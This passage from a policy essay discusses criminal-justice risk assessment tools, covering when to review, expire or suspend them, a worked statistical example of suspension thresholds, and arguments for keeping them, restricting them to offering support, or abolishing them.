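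A fixed review schedule can leave an outdated tool in use for years. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends an immediate reassessment when a system changes substantially, staff use it for a new purpose, its performance declines, a better alternative appears or new concerns about rights arise. Contracts should require vendors to announce changes and validate the tool again after updates. The agency should also be able to refuse an update that changes the risk.

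An agency should add changes in the law to that list of triggers. If a state shortens probation, for example, the tool's predictions can become wrong even though its code and performance figures have not yet changed.

A change in outcomes is another useful trigger for review, but the agency should check whether its own decisions caused the change before deciding whether to refit the tool.

An expiry date goes further by ending permission to use a tool unless the agency shows that it should continue. Under California's SB 36, an agency that misses its validation deadline can keep using its tool, whereas an expiry date would require it to stop. The date should allow enough time for an audit, which can take several years. The law also needs to specify what replaces the tool, or a court might return without preparation to setting bail according to the charge.

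### Thresholds for suspending a tool

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies set success criteria before a pilot begins and make a formal decision at the end. If the pilot reveals a constitutional violation or a harm that the agency cannot reduce, the agency should end the contract. Under the framework, each agency sets its own numerical thresholds.

Suppose a county randomly decides whether judges see each person's score, and keeps each person in the same group for two years. It measures how much showing the scores increases the percentage of people who receive a new jail sentence, and agrees to suspend the tool if the whole 95% confidence interval for that increase lies above one percentage point. Each group has 2,000 people, and 12% of those whose scores judges see receive a new jail sentence, compared with 9% of the others. The difference is three points, with an interval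 of about 1.1 to 4.9, so the county suspends the tool.

With 500 people in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.8. The smaller county would keep its tool even though the best estimate of the harm is the same. Under this rule, agencies with few cases would almost never have to stop using a tool.

The precautionary principle in the Ontario recommendations suggests a different rule for them. A county could keep the tool only if the results ruled out an increase of more than, say, five points. The larger county would meet this condition, although it would still have to suspend the tool under its own rule. The smaller county would not, so it would have to gather more data or stop using scores in decisions that can lead to jail. The drawback is that a small county might lose a helpful tool because it had too few cases to prove the tool was safe.

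Thresholds for suspending a tool should be based on comparing people assessed with and without it, not one year with the next. According to Michigan figures reported by Cartwright, assaults on US prison staff rose by 77% from 2019 to 2024, which is about 12% a year. A prison that had promised to suspend its classification tool if assaults rose by 10% in a year would have had to do so in an average year, even if the tool made no difference.

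Stopping a tool does not undo its effects. Prisoners remain at the security levels it helped to set, and any resulting jail sentences stay on people's records. An agency that finds harm should review current placements, tell courts and parole boards not to rely on old scores, and keep the data so that auditors can finish their work. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends contracts that give the agency ownership of its data and allow it to end the agreement over concerns about performance or rights.

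### The case for keeping the tools

People who want to keep the tools can argue that the alternatives are also flawed. In 2017, a pretrial detention workgroup set up by California's chief justice found that the state's bail system made liberty depend on money and worsened racial bias. Judges who decide without a tool also predict what defendants will do, and their predictions can be self-fulfilling. Researchers found racial bias in bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia.

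A tool is easier to examine than a judge's private opinion. An agency can publish the points the tool assigns, test them on thousands of past cases and correct a harmful item everywhere at once. In Utah, showing judges the PSA led them to require bail from fewer people, with no detectable rise in rearrests. Abolishing the tool there could lead to more cash bail.

The Council on Criminal Justice similarly says that an agency should ask whether AI makes the existing process more or less fair and effective, because serious decisions carry risks with or without AI. It adds that a tool used in court may make hidden biases explicit and measurable.

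This argument depends on agencies keeping and studying the evidence. Where records are as incomplete as Catalonia's, they may contain little usable evidence of a tool's effects.

### The case for using scores only to offer support

A middle position is to use scores to offer help, such as transport to court or drug treatment, but never to detain anyone, because mistakenly offering help does less harm than mistakenly detaining someone. A person who would have come to court anyway loses little if the agency offers her a lift, but if the same mistake puts her in jail, she may lose her job and plead guilty so that she can go home.

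This approach could also improve the data. When fewer people with high scores go to jail before trial, researchers can observe more of them in the community, which reduces the selective labels problem.

Help often comes with duties. If an officer records a missed counselling session as a violation, the help has become supervision, and the violation can raise the person's next risk score. Help should therefore be voluntary, and refusing it should not count against anyone in a later assessment.

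A high score also does not show who will benefit most from a programme. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, treating the youngest people first sometimes prevented more offences than treating those with the highest risk. A tool would be more useful if it estimated each person's risk with and without the programme, as supporters of explainability-in-context propose. A judge would still have to decide whom to detain, without a score to check her opinion against.

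### The case for abolition

Opponents can argue that the tools fail even when agencies follow good rules. Arrest data reflect policing, and a score can be accurate partly because of the harm it causes. Detecting that harm may require data on thousands of people over several years, which most counties cannot manage. Meanwhile, people with high scores bear the risk. In Dane County, the PSA produced no significant improvement in the outcomes the trial measured, so a similar county has little benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

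Courts can also release more people without scoring them. Harris County did so when it stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanors. California set bail at $0 for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies from April to June 2020. Many people who would otherwise have been eligible for the pilot programme were released without a risk assessment, according to the Judicial Council.

Both changes happened alongside other events, so they do not prove that release without scores is equally safe. Rules based on charges can have feedback effects too. If police bring more serious charges against one group for the same conduct, more of its members will stay in jail, which will affect their records.

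The case for abolishing the tools is therefore strongest for minor pretrial cases, where a rule of release leaves little to predict. It is weaker for parole and prison security, because boards and prison officers will still make predictions without a tool. In those settings, the agency should have to show that decisions made with the tool lead to better outcomes than decisions made without it. Louisiana's parole rule would be hard to defend even to people who want to keep risk assessment tools, because it lets no one use their judgement to correct the score.
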